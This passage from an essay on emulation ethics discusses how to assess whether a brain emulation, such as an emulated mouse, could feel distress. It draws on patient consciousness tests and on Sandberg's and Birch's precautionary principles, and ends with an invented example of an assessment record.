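| Shared fault | Tools that would all miss distress |
|---|---|
| No working output | Hand squeeze, pain scales, facial-recognition apps, painkiller trials scored by behaviour |
| Cannot understand speech or pay attention | Hand squeeze, commands followed in thought, interview |
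| No lasting memory | Every interview after the run, and tests of learned avoidance |
| No muscle activity in the signal | BIS, Entropy and Conox monitors |
| Low complexity while dreaming | PCI and the Lempel-Ziv complexity of ongoing EEG |
| Errors in the copied brain | Potentially all of them |

An emulation whose language circuits did not work would fail both the fMRI and EEG tests of command following every time, so the tests are not fully independent, even though they agreed little better than chance. Using both still seems to help. Of the 60 patients whom Bodien and colleagues found following commands only in their brain activity, 36 had taken both tests, although only about a third of all participants had. Some of the extra positives could be false alarms, since a second test adds another chance of one.

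The last row has no close equivalent in patients. Modellers have to guess some of an emulation's settings. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that many more are undetermined if nobody recorded the living brain's activity. A wrong guess could distort every test on that emulation, and running more tests would not reveal the mistake.

An assessor with time for only two tests should choose ones that fail for different reasons. With COVID-19, for example, a PCR test detects the virus early on, while an antibody test may become positive only weeks later, when the PCR test is likely to be negative again. For an emulated person who does not respond to spoken questions, a good second test might be whether the person learns to choose a virtual room where a simulated painkiller is on, because this requires movement and learning but not language.

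### Treating an emulation like the original

After several negative tests, an operator still has to decide how to treat the emulation. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed what is now known as the principle of assuming the most. Under this principle, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original "and treat it correspondingly" (quoted in BioEdge, *Great suffering software!*). An experiment that is too painful for a living mouse may therefore be too painful for an emulated one (IEET, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, 2015).

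If a laboratory would give a living mouse pain relief, it should look for a way to relieve the emulated mouse too. It can apply this rule immediately, without estimating a probability.

Critics can object that the rule protects a crude copy as much as an excellent one, and that no realistic test result would lift it. Sandberg himself worries about emulated people with incurable mental illnesses. If it would be wrong to let a living person in that condition die, it might also be wrong to switch off the emulation, and operators could end up with the expense of running large numbers of "patients" indefinitely.

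Pausing the emulations would avoid much of that expense. Ignoring a negative test result loses little when the result only lowers the probability from 24% to 22%. The objection is stronger for very crude models, where there may be good reason to doubt that the copy has the original's capacities at all.

The rule may also protect too little. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. A company that gave an emulated mouse the same legal protection as a living one might owe it almost nothing. Sandberg's rule therefore works better as an ethical standard, based on how people ought to treat a mouse, than as a legal one.

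### Birch's precautions

Birch wants to replace the question of whether something is sentient, meaning able to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, with an easier one. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people design precautions. He calls something an investigation priority if people's actions affect it and the evidence falls short of that standard, but further research could change this.

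At 26, Kate Bainbridge was unresponsive for about five months after an inflammation of the brain. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her treatment to her. When she could communicate again, she wrote that having her mouth suctioned had been terribly frightening, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

British guidelines from 2020 tell staff to treat signs such as groaning as discomfort unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Birch would drop that exception because nobody knows what such evidence would look like. He also wants doctors to consider a patient's interest in avoiding suffering in every important decision, even if the patient shows no signs of distress. Hawkins would consider pain relief for all such patients, whatever a scan shows, but notes that doctors have to weigh it against the need to keep patients alert enough for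 rehabilitation.

Birch proposes that a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse should count as a sentience candidate if it behaves in the ways that led us to take the living animal's sentience seriously. An emulated roundworm would be at most an investigation priority, because he classifies the living worm as one.

A silent emulation has no behaviour to compare, so it cannot pass this test. If an emulated mouse behaved like a mouse in a virtual body and someone then disconnected the body, it would make sense to still treat it as a candidate, since the same brain model is still running. An emulation that never had a body should at least be an investigation priority. Birch's rule for brain organoids suggests another way to qualify. He would count an organoid as a candidate if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that produced cycles of sleep and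 waking. An assessor could look for such cycles in an emulation without any behaviour.

Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to decide which precautions are proportionate, rather than automatically giving candidates the same protection as animals. The panels would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, does enough, goes no further than necessary, and is consistent with how society handles other risks. Birch accepts calculations like the ones above as evidence for a panel, but doesn't want them to settle the decision, because people disagree about the probabilities and values involved.

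The reliability of this procedure depends on the people who run it. Chomanski argues that regulators also have their own interests, and finds little solid evidence that ethical review boards protect research subjects. Animal emulations are especially vulnerable because they cannot complain or hire anyone to protect them. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, but admits that this would give the outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse.

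A laboratory with an emulated mouse today has no citizens' panel to consult. Birch says even one person can approximate the process by asking whether a decision could be justified to such a panel. A plan to continue the heat because the mouse made no movements would probably fail this test, since the emulated mouse has no body to move.

### The costs of assuming too much

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that knowingly risks creating artificial experience. Birch thinks the idea deserves debate but leans towards licences and codes of practice, because a ban would also have drawbacks. Researchers can manipulate an emulation more finely than a living brain, so they could learn a lot from it about how nervous systems work. Emulations might also replace some experiments on live animals. Chomanski adds that a ban could drive the work to unscrupulous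 people on a black market.

Concern for emulations could also draw attention away from beings that are more likely to suffer. Birch argues, about AI systems in general, that campaigns for their welfare might harm animals by competing with them for attention if the systems turn out not to be sentient.

How much weight to give the lost benefit for live animals depends on how many animals the emulation would replace and how many times it would be run. Suppose a laboratory replaces 100 live mice, all of which would have been in pain, with 100 runs of an emulation that each have a 22% chance of causing distress. The expected number of mice in distress, live or emulated, falls from 100 to 22. But an emulation is easy to run many more times, and with more than about 450 runs the expected number would be higher than before. The outcomes of the runs are also linked, because none causes distress if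 the emulation cannot experience anything, and most probably do if it can.

Animals may not benefit straight away. Sandberg pointed out in a talk reported by Gizmodo that developing accurate emulations will probably require experiments on living animals.

Most of these drawbacks come from bans or public campaigns, and laboratories have milder options. They can pause a harmful input, reuse old recordings or make fewer runs without abandoning emulation. This is harder for a laboratory that tests painkillers, because stopping the heat also stops the study. It could still start with the weakest input that can answer its question and limit the number of runs. These limits would lose some data, but they may prevent hundreds of painful episodes if the emulation does feel pain.

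### A model record for the emulated mouse

Suppose an outside assessor examines the laboratory's emulated mouse, which this time has no virtual body. The laboratory has already run the emulation 40 times with the heat signals and has kept recordings of three of those runs. The assessor makes no new runs with heat. The record might look like this (the results are invented for illustration).

**What was tested**

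| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from the paw | Reached the brain in all three recordings | Nociception, but not necessarily felt pain |
| Commands to move | No increase during the heat | Weak evidence against distress, since frightened mice often freeze |
| Smell of food, one new run | Activity resembled recordings from live mice | The model can respond to at least one input |

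**What could not be tested**

| Question | Reason |
|---|---|
| Pain behaviour | No body, so the pain score could be anywhere from 0 to 6 |
| Response to a painkiller | The model has no opioid receptors |
| Learned avoidance | Connection strengths are fixed, and the program restores the saved state after each run |
| Effect of missing body signals | A programmer set all hormone levels to default values |
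| Accuracy of the copy | Nobody recorded this mouse's brain activity before the scan |
| The other 37 heat runs | The laboratory kept no recordings |
| Capacity for experience | No clinical test can establish it |

The record should also give the assessor's estimate and the reasons for it. Here the estimated probability of distress during the heat was 24% before the checks and is 22% to 24% after them. The lower figure assumes that the missing movement commands are as informative as the illustrative test, and the upper figure assumes that they are uninformative.

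Stating a probability as a number is safer than using a verbal label. British government analysts use a scale on which "realistic possibility" applies only to probabilities of about 40% or more, and "remote chance" to anything up to 5%. Birch objects to both labels, since one in 20 is not very remote. On that scale, a single negative test would lower the 6% in the first example to a "remote chance".

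In the last entry, the laboratory states what it will do. In this case it will stop the heat, keep the saved state and the recordings, and ask for a new review if anyone adds a body or a better model of pain. The laboratory also records who did the checks and who paid for them. Birch's suggested code of practice would require laboratories to disclose how many sentience candidates they create, so the record should also include the total number of runs and copies.

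The laboratory might want to summarise all this as "The emulation showed no sign of distress". That would be true, but it would also be true of an emulation in agony with its outputs disconnected. An accurate version would be:

In recordings of three of the 40 heat runs, we found no increase in commands to move. The emulation has no body, so it could not show pain through behaviour. Distress remains possible, and nobody has established how often this method detects it in an emulated mouse.

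A laboratory should report "no sign of distress" only if it states, in the same sentence or the next, which signs it looked for, whether they could have appeared, and how often the method misses distress, or that this rate is unknown. If a press release has room for only one sentence, the laboratory should write, "We could not determine whether the emulated mouse was in distress."
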